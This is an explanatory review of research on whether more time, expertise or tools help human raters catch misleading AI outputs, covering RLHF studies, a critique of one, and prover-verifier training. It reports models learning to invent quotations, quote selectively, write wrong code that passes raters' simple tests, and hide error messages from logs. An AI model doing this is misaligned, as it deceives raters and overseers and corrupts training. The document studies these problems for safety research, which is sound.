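# Rater time, expertise and tools as protection against misleading AI outputs

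## What does it mean to say that a rater has been misled, and how is it measured?

Companies that build AI models pay people, called raters, to judge whether the models' outputs are correct or good, and these judgments often become training data. Raters sometimes approve a wrong answer because its presentation is convincing. A wrong output that is likely to win approval in this way is misleading, whether or not anyone intended it to be. Raters might be harder to fool if they had more time for each judgment, knew the subject, or could run code or search the web. Most of the evidence on these remedies comes from experiments on reading comprehension and programming with models from 2022 to 2024. The experiments do not all count the same thing, so "misled" needs to be defined first.

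### From a verdict to a training signal

A rater's mistake matters beyond the single answer because of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people score highly. Developers first ask raters to score a model's outputs or pick the better of two. They then use these judgments to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how a rater would score an output. Finally, the AI model produces many new outputs, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the AI model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. No human looks at most of these new outputs. If raters tend to approve answers that contain quotations without checking the quotations, the reward model can learn to score such answers highly, and training will then make the AI model more likely to produce quotations, genuine or not.

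The usual mathematical account of the comparison step is simple. Suppose that what the model did in case A has a true worth G(A), and in case B a true worth G(B). The rater then prefers A with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β · (G(A) − G(B)))),

where β expresses how reliably the rater picks the better one. If both are worth the same, the choice is a coin toss; if A is far better, the rater nearly always picks A. As Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, recall from earlier work, enough choices of this kind determine the differences in worth between all cases, and training needs nothing more. The result assumes, however, that the rater observes everything on which the worth depends.

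Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three quantities that tend to be conflated in RLHF. True correctness, R\*, is what the developer wants. Establishing it usually takes experts without a time limit, often several of them, which is too expensive for training at scale. Human approval, R^human, is the verdict of an individual rater who is under time pressure and therefore prone to shortcuts and oversights. The training reward, R^train, is a cheap automatic substitute for human approval, normally a reward model. Researchers check a rater's verdict against a gold label, a trusted verdict on the same output that stands in for true correctness.

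The programming half of the same study illustrates how much the three can differ. Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model. In a pilot, raters mostly wrote a couple of simple tests, 2.4 per program on average, so the researchers defined the training reward as passing the two simplest tests available for the problem. This crude rule correlated with the raters' verdicts more strongly than true correctness did (0.59 versus 0.49), and almost as strongly as one rater's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63).

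Training directly increases the training reward. Human approval will rise with it to the extent that the reward model shares the raters' weaknesses, and correctness will rise only if being right is a feasible way to earn the reward. In the experiments of Wen and colleagues, approval rose after RLHF while correctness hardly changed. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a related divergence in a benchmark set in a marketplace. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the evaluator's top rating, a 48% increase, while vague wording, unverified claims and other misleading language became more frequent. However, satisfaction is a looser measure than a verdict of "correct", so these figures do not show how often anyone accepted a falsehood.

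### Counting the rater's mistakes

The basic measure is the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that raters judge correct. A rater who approves 40 of 100 wrong answers has a false positive rate of 40%, regardless of how they judge correct answers.

That number alone does not show that the rater was misled. The rater may have approved some of the 40 answers because of unfamiliarity with the subject, and others because of tiredness. Persuadability isolates the effect of presentation by measuring how much the false positive rate rises when wrong outputs are presented more convincingly. Suppose our rater approves 40 of 100 wrong answers when they are plainly stated, and 65 of the same 100 when each comes with a good argument. The rater's persuadability is 65 − 40 = 25 percentage points. This difference reflects presentation alone only if both conditions use the same wrong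 answers, or at least ones that would be equally hard to spot if presented the same way.

Few studies have run this comparison directly. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) comes close. The researchers recruited high-school graduates online and showed each of them eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance examination, which were too hard for most of them to solve. The AI's answer was right for four problems and wrong for the other four. One group saw the answer alone, another saw it with an argument in its favour, and a third saw it with arguments on both sides. Two further groups saw the model's reasoning or a summary of it. The last column shows false trust, the paper's term for the share of approved answers that are wrong.

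| What the rater saw | Wrong answers approved | Correct answers approved | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 54.2% | 60.4% | 47.3% |
| Answer with an argument for it | 58.0% | 74.0% | 43.9% |
| Answer with arguments for and against | 46.9% | 67.7% | 40.9% |

By the definition above, the one-sided argument produced a persuadability of 3.8 points. Each group had 25 people who each judged four wrong answers, so this is a difference of about four judgments in a hundred, which chance alone would often produce. The table is more useful for comparing the measures. The one-sided argument raised approval of correct answers by 13.6 points, much more than it raised approval of wrong ones, so false trust fell even though the false positive rate rose. Reporting only false trust would have made the argument look protective. False trust also depends on the proportion of outputs that are wrong,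 here half, and would change with that proportion even if the raters behaved the same way.

Approval of correct answers also matters because a rater who rejects everything has a false positive rate of zero but is useless. A remedy for misleading outputs should make raters better at telling right from wrong, and a lower false positive rate can also come from plain suspicion. In the study by Palod and colleagues, only the arguments for and against both noticeably lowered the false positive rate and noticeably raised approval of correct answers compared with the answer alone, though the numbers were again small.

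### Misled, or short of information

Raters who saw only the answer approved 54.2% of the wrong answers, about the rate expected from guessing. It would be odd to call them misled, because they had no way to check the answers and had seen nothing meant to convince them. A high false positive rate with low persuadability indicates that a rater lacks the information or knowledge to judge. A misled rater could have rejected the plain version of a wrong answer but accepts the convincing version.

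The right remedy depends largely on source access, meaning whether the rater can consult the text, data or program that determines the right answer. In an example from Lang and colleagues, an AI agent tries to install software on a user's computer and the installation fails. The agent can leave the error message in the log or redirect it so that the system discards it. The rater sees only the log. If the log contains no error message, the agent might have left the system untouched, or the installation might have failed and the message been discarded. If the rater assumes that the agent left the system untouched, the hidden failure gets a better score than the visible one, and RLHF will train the agent to hide its errors. Checking the computer would help this rater, but spending another hour on the log would not, because the evidence isn't there.

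To make this precise, Lang and colleagues replace the true worth of what happened, G, by G_obs, the worth that the rater expects after seeing only part of it. The overestimation error for a given course of events s is

E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s)),

which is zero whenever the rater's estimate is accurate or too low. Standard RLHF in this setting maximises G_obs. The authors prove, for the case in which what happens fixes what the rater sees, that a model which is optimal by G_obs but not by G must show at least one of two faults. It may make its work look better than it is, which they call deceptive inflation, or it may pay a real cost to make a good impression, which they call overjustification. An agent that fills the log with needless detail to reassure the rater is a case of the latter. So although ignorance and being misled are different things in a single judgment, training can turn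 the one into the other: a model can learn to exploit whatever the rater is unable to see.

Access to the source matters for the reward model as well as for the human rater. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reports that, in Wen and colleagues' code for the reading task, the reward model received the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but not the passage. It could therefore reward only what sounded right. The model being trained received a passage cut so short that in about 86 to 88% of cases it did not contain enough information to determine the answer. Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information by design, since human evaluation is limited in the same way. The criticism concerns how the misleading model was trained. The human raters did have the passage, and nobody has rerun that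 part of the study.

### The two main test tasks

Measuring a false positive rate requires tasks that have a trusted answer but take a lot of work to solve. Researchers have used two datasets for this more often than others.

QuALITY (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) consists of 6,737 multiple-choice questions on stories and articles. The texts average 5,159 tokens (words or pieces of words), or somewhat under 4,000 words. The question writers read the whole text first and were paid more for questions that a hurried reader would get wrong. Three or five other people then read the text without a time limit and answered the questions. The majority vote among their answers and the writer's became the gold label. Pang and colleagues discarded questions without a clear majority and those that most readers found ambiguous, which left 88.4% of the original set. The gold label is a careful human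 judgment and can be wrong; in about 4% of cases it differs from the answer the writer had in mind. Wen and colleagues reduced each question's four options to two, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one, and had the model pick one and argue for it.

APPS is a set of 10,000 programming problems with ready-made tests, which Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues collected from programming websites (*Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, 2021). Each test supplies an input and the output that a correct program should return. A program counts as correct if it passes every test, and the rater does not see these tests. Wen and colleagues give an average of 34 tests per problem for their version; Hendrycks and colleagues report 21.2 for the half of the dataset reserved for evaluation. Some problems have only two tests, which makes their gold labels less reliable. When Hendrycks and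 colleagues examined 12 programs that had passed both tests of a two-test problem, 8 were wrong. These errors were a small fraction of all attempts, because the model used at the time rarely passed the tests. But a wrong program that passes the hidden tests still gets the gold label "correct", so a rater who approves it is not counted as mistaken. The measured false positive rate on APPS may therefore be somewhat too low.

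The two tasks also differ in how closely they measure persuadability. Wen and colleagues asked raters how confident they were that an output was correct, in steps from 0 to 100%, and counted anything above 50% as approval. They then compared the false positive rate before and after RLHF on only the questions that both versions of the model got wrong. QuALITY questions had two options, so both versions must have chosen the same wrong answer, and only their arguments differed. The rise in the false positive rate on QuALITY is therefore close to a measure of persuadability in the strict sense. On APPS, a program can be wrong in many ways. The program written after RLHF may be more convincing, or its error may just be harder to find, and we can't tell which from this comparison.

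### What time, expertise and tools could change

More time mainly affects how much of the material the rater inspects. In the experiments of Wen and colleagues, raters had three minutes for a QuALITY question. Reading the average text alone takes about a quarter of an hour at 240 words a minute, a common reading speed, so most raters must have searched for relevant passages and relied on the model's argument for the rest. Expertise affects which errors the rater recognises in the material they inspect. A novice can look for ten minutes at a line of code that will fail on an unusual input and miss the problem that an experienced programmer notices. Tools supply evidence from outside the output. The result of running a program depends on what the program does, however persuasive the accompanying explanation is, but the rater still has to think of an input that exposes the fault.

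These remedies can lower the false positive rate without changing persuadability. Suppose that extra time reduces the approvals given by the rater in the earlier example from 40 to 20 for plain wrong answers and from 65 to 45 for well-argued ones. The rater makes far fewer mistakes, yet a good argument still adds 25 approvals. This clearly improves the training data, but it may do less to improve the direction in which training pushes the model, because arguing well for a wrong answer is rewarded as much as before.

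Wen and colleagues did not vary rater time, expertise or tools. Raters judging answers about a passage always had the passage and three minutes, while those judging programs had ten minutes and could run the program. All had relevant experience, and the paper lists the lack of raters with differing abilities as a limitation. The before-and-after figures therefore measure how the model's training affected raters under fixed conditions. Other experiments are needed to determine whether more time or better-qualified raters would have reduced the effect.

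## How often are raters with only minutes fooled by models trained to win approval?

Wen and colleagues used about 150 hours of human evaluation to test whether RLHF makes a model's wrong outputs harder to catch. They hired readers through the freelance marketplace Upwork and programmers mainly from universities. The readers were native English speakers, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. The programmers were computer science or electronic engineering students with Python experience, and some had done competitive programming.

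Before the main experiment, the researchers had each recruit judge ten outputs and dropped those who did badly. They kept 35 of 45 readers, dropping people with very low accuracy, particularly those who blindly agreed with the model's arguments. They kept only 10 of 20 programmers. Some of those dropped had submitted verdicts that looked like ChatGPT's, and others had written tests in the wrong input format and then declared the program faulty. The results therefore come from the more careful recruits, and an unfiltered group would probably have made more mistakes.

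Raters had up to three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program, and did not know whether the output came from the model before or after RLHF. No rater saw the same question twice. Raters earned $3 for a correct verdict on a reading question and $1.50 for a wrong one. For programs, their pay also depended on their stated confidence.

| Stated confidence in the verdict on a program | Pay if right | Pay if wrong |
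|---|---|---|
| 100% | $9 | $1 |
| 75% | $4 | $2 |
| Unsure | $2 | $2 |

Under this scheme, a rater with no idea whether a program was correct would earn, on average, $5 by claiming full confidence, $3 by claiming 75% and $2 by saying they were unsure. Wen and colleagues deliberately discouraged unsure verdicts, and they warn against reading the confidence figures as probabilities. The raters still had a financial reason to be right, so indifference does not explain their mistakes well.

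The researchers used two small models, each with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). For reading, they first trained Llama 2 to imitate answers and arguments from an earlier experiment. For programming, they first trained DeepSeek-Coder to imitate the sample solutions in APPS. RLHF came after this step, so "before RLHF" means a model that could already do the task in the required format.

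The reading model was trained with RLHF twice, each time with a different reward model. The task-specific reward model was trained on 8,525 verdicts that raters in an earlier study had given, without a time limit, on arguments about QuALITY texts. The general one was trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a request, see two models' answers and pick the better one. The programming run used the two-test rule instead.

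### The rise in false positives

The raters judged outputs on 250 questions per task. The results for the three training runs were as follows.

| Task and training reward | False positive rate before and after RLHF | Share of all verdicts that were mistaken, before and after | Change in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | +6.0 points |
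| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | +14.3 points |

Approval alone would have suggested progress in all three cases. Because correctness hardly changed, the table also makes it possible to work out where the additional approvals went. Let a be the share of outputs that are correct and approved, b the share that are wrong and approved, and c the share that are correct. Then

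approval = a + b, and mistaken verdicts = b + (c − a).

Adding the two equations gives b = (approval + mistaken verdicts − c) / 2, and subtracting them gives a = (approval − mistaken verdicts + c) / 2. If c stays the same, the share of programs wrongly approved rose by about 14 percentage points, while the share rightly approved did not rise. With the task-specific reward model, the share of answers wrongly approved rose by about 11 points and the share rightly approved fell by about 5. The raters had therefore become worse at telling right from wrong, not just more generous.

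Because of how Wen and colleagues drew their sample, both versions of the model were wrong on roughly 100 questions per task, so chance could move each false positive rate by about ten points in either direction. The increases of 18 to 24 points are larger than chance would easily produce. They were also spread across most raters. After the model was trained, 71% of readers made more mistakes in the run with the task-specific reward model, 76% did in the run with the general one, and 90% of programmers did. The p-values were 0.003 for both reading runs and 0.049 for programming, where there were only ten raters and the result just meets the usual threshold of 0.05.

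Raters did not put in less effort after RLHF. Readers used the full three minutes on answers from both versions of the model. Programmers spent an average of 558 seconds on programs written after RLHF, against 540 before, and wrote slightly more varied tests. After RLHF, more readers reported full confidence that wrong answers were correct. Programmers' confidence in wrong programs shifted mostly to 75%, perhaps because people who know how hard these problems are hesitate to call any program free of errors.

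Even before RLHF, readers approved between 41% and 47% of wrong answers, although they had the passage in front of them and only two options to choose from. Tossing a coin would have led them to approve half. Programmers did better but still approved almost three in ten wrong programs. "Unsure" counted as a rejection, so these figures may slightly overstate the readers' ability to reject wrong answers.

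### How the wrong outputs misled

The reading model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but the inventions fitted the answer better afterward. One question was about what redirecting funds to open-access journals, which are free to read, would achieve. The initial model supported the wrong option with general remarks about publishers' income. After RLHF, the model supported the same option with what looked like quotations from economic studies, including dollar amounts. The rater accepted the answer and gave the statistics as the reason.

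A rater can expose an invented quotation by searching the passage for it. Selective quotation is harder to deal with because the words are in the text. Wen and colleagues give the example of a question about whether the Belphins, beings in a science-fiction story, are robots or an alien race. The model wrongly chose the alien race both before and after RLHF, and both times it supported its answer with fragments of the story. Raters noticed that the initial model's fragment was irrelevant to the question, but they judged the fragments chosen after RLHF to be the evidence needed.

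Some of the change came from the loss of obvious signs of error. The initial model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, so raters could tell that something was wrong even if they had not found the relevant passage. After RLHF, the model's arguments defended one answer throughout. Their causal reasoning could still be faulty, but the faults were less obvious. Hurried readers who rely on such signs lose a useful shortcut when a model becomes consistent, even if its answers are no worse than before.

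Programmers also used shortcuts, often starting by looking for lines that might fail on extreme inputs. In one problem, the program had to determine whether a cinema clerk who starts with no change can give change to everyone in a queue of people holding notes of different values. The initial program used the previous two customers' notes without checking that there had been two customers, and raters spotted this at once. The program written after RLHF was also wrong but had no such line. It passed all five tests the raters wrote, and they approved it.

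Wrong programs written after RLHF could commonly pass all three to five tests that a rater wrote, while wrong programs from the initial model typically failed the first. Training had rewarded the model for passing the kind of simple test that raters tend to write. The programs also became harder to read. They had fewer helper functions (short, named pieces that each do one job) and a higher cyclomatic complexity, which is a count of the independent paths through a program. In one pair, the initial model's program passed 58.3% of the hidden tests and the one written after RLHF passed only 26.8%. Raters rejected the better program, because its mistake was in a short function that they could easily read, and approved the worse one. The researchers selected this pair and the other examples as illustrations, so the examples show how a rater can go wrong but not how often each cause was at work.

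Wen and colleagues also tried to catch these errors without human raters, using a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Other researchers had deliberately trained a model to write flawed programs when a certain trigger appeared, and a similar probe had recognised those programs almost perfectly. Applied to the RLHF model's wrong programs, the method did little better than guessing. Success at detecting deliberate sabotage therefore did not predict success at detecting errors that arose from training on a flawed reward.

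### Training on the right answers instead

If flaws in the training reward cause the effect, rewarding true correctness should remove most of it. Wen and colleagues tested this with a control run that rewarded the reading model only for choosing the right answer and the programming model only for passing every test in APPS. Raters then judged outputs on 160 of the 250 questions.

Correctness increased in both tasks, which suggests that the training procedure itself worked. The false positive rate rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards, and approval rose only slightly or fell. Programmers became more confident, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. Readers more often said they were unsure, because the explanations were unconvincing.

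The readers' uncertainty arises because the reward in the control run depended only on the chosen answer, so it did not encourage the model to write a better argument. The run shows that arguments do not become much more persuasive when persuasion is not rewarded. It does not show what would happen if the reward also depended on an accurate assessment of the argument, which is what a developer would want if people are to read the explanations. The programming result is easier to interpret because the program that the rater inspects is also what earns the reward.

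### Was this ordinary RLHF?

Wen and colleagues presented the misleading outputs as an unintended result of standard practice, a claim that has since been seriously challenged. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, which Chandna, Fluri and Carroll posted in December 2025, began as an attempt to build on the study. When they reran the original code, they noticed that after RLHF the reading model chose a single letter, either A or B, for about 98% of its answers. The published pre-RLHF model already answered B in 88.5% of cases.

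They traced the problem to the code, which cut each story off after 482 tokens, although Llama 2 can take in 4,096. The average QuALITY text has about 5,000 tokens, so the model saw roughly the first tenth of a typical story. The estimate that 86 to 88% of questions were unanswerable from what remained comes from GPT-4o, which compared the full and shortened texts. GPT-4o is fallible, but it answered 92 to 95% of the questions correctly from the full texts, and so much of each story was cut that a figure in this region is plausible.

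The reward model did not see the story either, so the AI model had almost no way to earn a higher reward by being right and could only improve its argument. One would expect a rise in persuasive wrong answers from this setup, so the rise is weak evidence about training in which the model can reach correct answers.

The criticism is milder for programming. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that about a third of the problem descriptions (they give both 30% and 35%) were cut off at the limit of 384 tokens. The programs were also limited to 384 tokens, which may have favoured dense code. That would be a more mundane explanation for why raters found the programs harder to read. But most problem descriptions were complete, and a correct program would have passed the two tests that decided the reward, so being right was a feasible way to earn approval, though not the only one.

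The critics reran one of the three training runs, the reading task with the general reward model. They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can process much longer texts, and gave both the model and the reward model the full story. They also had the model reason before it answered, and in the reward model's instructions they warned against quotations that do not match the story word for word. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF. In the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

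In a further run, the critics kept the newer model and the other changes but restored the shortened stories and again withheld the story from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which confirms that access to the story made a very large difference. Reward hacking means that a model earns more reward without getting better at what the reward is supposed to measure. The critics define it more narrowly, as training reward rising while accuracy falls, and by that definition it did not occur in this run. The missing text therefore cannot fully explain why accuracy fell in the original setup, although the critics say in their summary that it does. The change of model or the reasoning step must also have contributed, but no run separated the two. One might also object to the critics' definition, because Wen and colleagues were worried about reward rising without a matching gain in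 correctness, and a run in which reward rises while accuracy stays near chance still fits that description.

There are so few runs partly because computing resources were limited, and each run needed eight high-end graphics processors for about three days. The critics did not rerun the task-specific version and did only some exploratory checks on programming. They do not dispute that training on human feedback can create incentives to mislead people, but they argue that this study cannot show how strong those incentives are in normal training.

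Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the original study's first author defended the restrictions as realistic by pointing to an earlier experiment with QuALITY, in which human judges had not seen the whole story either. The critics answered that those judges had other aids for assessing an argument, and that the published paper does not mention the restrictions. The original authors also argued that popular training software commonly cuts inputs short, and that companies without the computing power of a leading laboratory may have to accept this. They still regard the misleading behaviour as unintended, but concede that where to draw the line is debatable.

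The reply is more persuasive about the reward model than about the AI model. A hurried human cannot read 5,000 tokens, and a reward model trained on hurried verdicts will miss some of the same errors. But even a hurried reader who has the text can look up a quotation, and the reward model had no text to check. Nor do the limits of human raters require the AI model to answer questions about a story without access to it. Developers who found this fault in their own training would presumably fix it.

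### What remains of the result

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll had no human raters, so they neither repeated nor refuted the measurements of false positives. Those measurements record how often selected, paid and reasonably diligent people accepted particular wrong outputs under a time limit, and a flaw in how the outputs were produced does not change those verdicts. An answer with a well-chosen misleading quotation fooled readers more often than a clumsy one, and presumably would have done so even if a person had written both.

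The study is not a sound basis for predicting that ordinary RLHF will raise the false positive rate by around 20 points. The reading runs are weak evidence because the model had so little opportunity to be right. The programming run is better evidence, but its reward was a rule of thumb based on two easy tests, and a developer with 34 tests available would be unlikely to train on only the two simplest. Both models were also too small to do their tasks well. A more capable model can often earn approval by solving the problem, but it may also make subtler errors when it fails. Results from a 7-billion-parameter model offer little guidance on which effect would be larger.

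The rerun also leaves a gap here. At 72% accuracy, the retrained model was still wrong on more than a quarter of the questions, and nobody showed those wrong answers to raters. Having fewer wrong answers clearly helps anyone who uses the model, but the false positive rate could still be as high as in the original study, or higher, because it measures how often raters are fooled by the wrong answers they see, not how many wrong answers there are.

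Wen and colleagues did not vary time, expertise or tools, which is still the main limitation of their study for the question of protecting raters. The programming raters were fooled less often than the readers. Their ten minutes, their training or their ability to run code may have helped, but the tasks, the models and the kinds of error also differed, and the design cannot separate these influences.

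### Harder to judge without any reward for approval

Outputs can also become harder to check when training doesn't use raters' judgments. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied this at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, using models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school math word problems. They first trained a model only to reach the correct final answer. It became very good at this, but its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways, and became largely unintelligible late in training.

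The researchers then had 75 contractors judge solutions from various stages of training. Each contractor had 45 seconds to decide whether the whole solution was valid, a stricter question than whether the final answer was right. The researchers told them not to use calculators, scratch paper or the internet. Contractors saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, worked for at most four hours in total to limit learning and fatigue, and were paid for completing the task, with no bonus for accuracy. After removing four people who did no better than chance, the researchers had 15,983 judgments.

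Contractors could reliably tell right from wrong in solutions written before this training. They were slower and less accurate with solutions written afterwards, especially on problems that the model itself could not solve consistently. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), OpenAI's summary of the work, reports nearly twice as many errors as before. These include rejections of correct solutions as well as approvals of wrong ones, and some may be guesses about confusing solutions. The study does not give a separate false positive rate for this comparison, so the doubling cannot be compared directly with the figures from Wen and colleagues.

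Training on true correctness did comparatively little harm in the control run described above, but the reading half of that run is consistent with this result. Rewarding only the answer left readers with poor explanations and more doubt. The programmers did better, but they had ten minutes and could run the code, while the contractors had 45 seconds and only the text. The two studies also trained very different models for different lengths of time. Together, they suggest that rewarding true correctness removes an incentive to produce convincing errors but doesn't ensure that anyone can follow the result.

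### Training for solutions that can be checked

Kirchner and colleagues wanted to keep solutions legible, meaning that people can follow them well enough to spot any mistakes. Their method is a game between a large model, the prover, which writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, which scores them. The prover has to write solutions that the verifier scores highly, but they must be correct when it plays the helpful role and wrong when it plays the sneaky role.

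Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of each round the researchers train a fresh verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using examples from all earlier rounds. Tricks that worked on the previous verifier are now among the examples of wrong solutions, so they lose much of their force. The prover then trains against the new verifier. For each problem it writes a batch of solutions, and V′ is a solution's score minus the average score of the batch. The reward is

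- V′, if V′ is above zero and the solution suits the role (correct for helpful, wrong for sneaky);
- −V′, if V′ is above zero but the solution does not suit the role;
- −1, if V′ is zero or below.

The rule penalises unconvincing solutions whether or not they are correct. The researchers also tried a version that put the role first and gave every solution of the wrong kind the same low score, but it worked less well. They suspect that the two roles then drifted into different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart by surface features without learning to find mistakes.

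With the first version of the reward, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately from round to round. By the end, they did as well as they had on the initial model's solutions, although the prover now solved considerably more problems. The training didn't use the contractors' verdicts, so legibility to a small model had carried over, at least partly, to people who had 45 seconds to judge a solution.

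According to OpenAI, the method achieved only about half of the improvement in accuracy that training for correctness alone had brought, a shortfall that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. They suggest avoiding it by letting one model find the answer by whatever means work best and having a second model turn the solution into a form that others can check. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* takes up this idea by training the solver for correctness first and then training a "translator" to rewrite the fixed solution in checkable form.

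The human result may not extend to other kinds of problems or checking conditions. Grade-school problems have short, fairly standard solutions and known answers, and the training depends on those answers. The evaluation also left out problems for which a prover produced only correct or only incorrect solutions, about a third in each round, so the contractors judged work on problems of middling difficulty for the model. Everyone had 45 seconds and no tools, so the experiment shows that the form of a solution affects how well a hurried person can check it, but not how much a calculator or a few more minutes would have helped.

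### The size of the verifier, and the flawed pilot

In the main human experiment, the verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computation as the prover's. Kirchner and colleagues also tried other ratios. Later training went much the same way at ratios from about a thousandth to about a sixtieth, but at one ten-thousandth it became unstable and the solutions degenerated. For example, a solution to a problem about a father's age concluded that he had paid 385 dollars.

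A verifier as large as the prover did not work well either. It did not become more robust from round to round, and the prover ended up accurate but hard to follow. The researchers think a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, but they say poor tuning may have caused the failures at both extremes. Within the range that worked, larger verifiers were harder to fool. When separate sneaky provers were trained to attack them, a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size withstood every attack after the first round, within the 8,000 training steps allowed. A verifier a thousandth of the prover's size remained vulnerable to some attacks until round four.

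The sneaky prover was trained to produce misleading outputs. These were often absurd in early rounds, but later the errors became small and isolated. In one problem, two flatmates share the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, and a gallon of paint costs $50 and covers 400. The solution is sound until it divides 1,150 by 400 and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875. It then rounds up to four gallons instead of three and charges each flatmate $100 instead of $75, with no further errors for a rater to catch.

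The only human judgments of such solutions come from an earlier pilot, whose flaws the researchers disclose. Ten contractors had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over a month. They caught a comparatively large share of the sneaky solutions, but that share fell in later rounds. Because the order was fixed, the decline could reflect subtler errors or tired contractors. If the contractors instead got better with practice, the true decline would be larger than measured. The human results for the equal-sized verifier come from the same pilot, so they have the same weakness.

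The pilot also included a training scheme that resembles RLHF more closely than the game with two roles does. The prover's reward was the verifier's score, whether or not the solution was correct, and training continued until fewer than a fifth of its solutions were right. The verifier then learned from these failures and a new round began. Contractors' accuracy did not differ significantly across three rounds. With ten people and the same fixed order, this result is too weak to establish that repeatedly correcting a reward model leaves human raters no better off. But it provides no evidence that making a reward model harder to fool will by itself make the outputs easier for people to judge.

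## Does more time make raters harder to fool?

Wen et al. and Kirchner et al. kept their time limits fixed, so neither study shows what effect giving raters more time for each judgment would have had. The largest measured gap between hurried and unhurried readers comes from the creation of QuALITY, a dataset of questions about long stories and articles.

### Forty seconds compared with a full reading

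Pang and colleagues had five people answer each question under a strict time limit. After seeing the question and its four options, each person had 40 seconds to skim the text or search it for keywords, then 5 seconds to choose an answer once the text disappeared. Most of the five chose wrongly on 49.9% of the questions. The researchers also gave each of 367 questions on 20 texts to three new people, who read the whole text with no time limit. Their majority answer matched the gold label on 93.5% of these questions, and on 89.1% of the ones that most hurried readers had got wrong.

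The researchers wanted a gap of this kind, and the bonuses for question writers encouraged it. The figure for the hard half also overstates the effect of time. Questions were put in that half because one group of hurried readers did badly on them, and some of those readers may just have been unlucky. A second group of hurried readers would have got some of these questions right, so time did not raise performance on the hard half all the way from zero to 89.1%. The overall contrast, between about half of the questions and 93.5%, does not have this second problem.

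The readers in this exercise saw the answer options without any arguments for them, and those who chose wrongly after 40 seconds lacked information. The gap indicates how much a rater can gain by reading the source, but it doesn't measure how easily raters are persuaded.

### One to five minutes, with arguments on both sides

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) reduced each QuALITY question to two options, the right answer and a tempting wrong one, and hired 14 experienced writers to argue for them. When a rater chose the answer a writer had defended, the writer earned $0.10 if it was right and $0.50 if it was wrong. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three short quotations from the text.

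The 194 raters in the main experiment had 90 seconds with the text. They worked in turn with the text alone, with the quotations added, and with both the quotations and the arguments added. The quotations helped, but the arguments did not. In about half of the questions, the wrong option was one that had attracted hurried readers and that careful readers had considered the best wrong answer. On these questions, accuracy was 68.0% with the text alone, 73.3% with the quotations added, and 71.7% with both added.

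In an earlier pilot with 55 raters, the researchers also varied the time limit. They started with 60 seconds, but several raters complained that they could not read the arguments in that time, so half of the questions in the second round had a limit of 90 seconds, and half in the third round had 120. Accuracy hardly changed. If anything, raters did slightly worse with 120 seconds than with 90.

One reason is that most raters did not use the time they had. In the main experiment, the median rater submitted an answer after 69 seconds with the text alone, 54 with the quotations and 57 with the arguments. Raters who took longer on average were not noticeably more accurate. But this compares different people, and slow readers may need the extra time to reach the same accuracy, so the same person might still do better by slowing down.

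The raters also had little financial reason to slow down. They earned $0.15 per question plus $0.40 for a correct answer, so a rater who was right 70% of the time could expect $0.43 for about a minute's work. Reading the whole story would have taken another quarter of an hour and added only $0.12 to that, even if it had made the rater certain of the answer. A longer time limit therefore changes little for raters when using it lowers their hourly pay.

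Presentation may have influenced these hurried raters. For every ten extra words in an argument, they chose the option it defended about 1.2 percentage points more often, although arguments for right and wrong answers did not differ significantly in length. Each additional quotation added 4.2 points with arguments present and 2.8 without them. These effects are small, but a model trained on raters' approval could learn to write longer arguments and use more quotations.

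The next experiment, reported in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), gave raters much more time, up to five minutes for each judgment. The researchers tried out 32 freelancers and kept the 16 who performed best. These raters judged each question once after the opening arguments and again after a round of counter-arguments, and they could abstain. Partway through, the researchers changed the bonuses, raising how sure a rater had to be for answering to pay better than abstaining from 60% to 75%. The table gives the first judgments.

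| What the rater had besides the text | Incentive to abstain | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations | Weak | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% |
| Quotations and arguments | Weak | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% |
| Quotations | Strong | 63.3% | 13.7% | 23.0% |
| Quotations and arguments | Strong | 60.6% | 13.3% | 26.1% |

With the weak incentive, raters who saw arguments chose the wrong answer 3.3 percentage points more often, but the difference was not statistically significant. The counter-arguments did not help either. Accuracy was 72.2% after raters saw them, compared with 74.8% without any arguments. Paying raters to abstain had a larger effect on the number of wrong choices, mostly because raters answered less often. When raters saw arguments and chose to answer, their accuracy rose only from 78% to 82%, which could also be chance.

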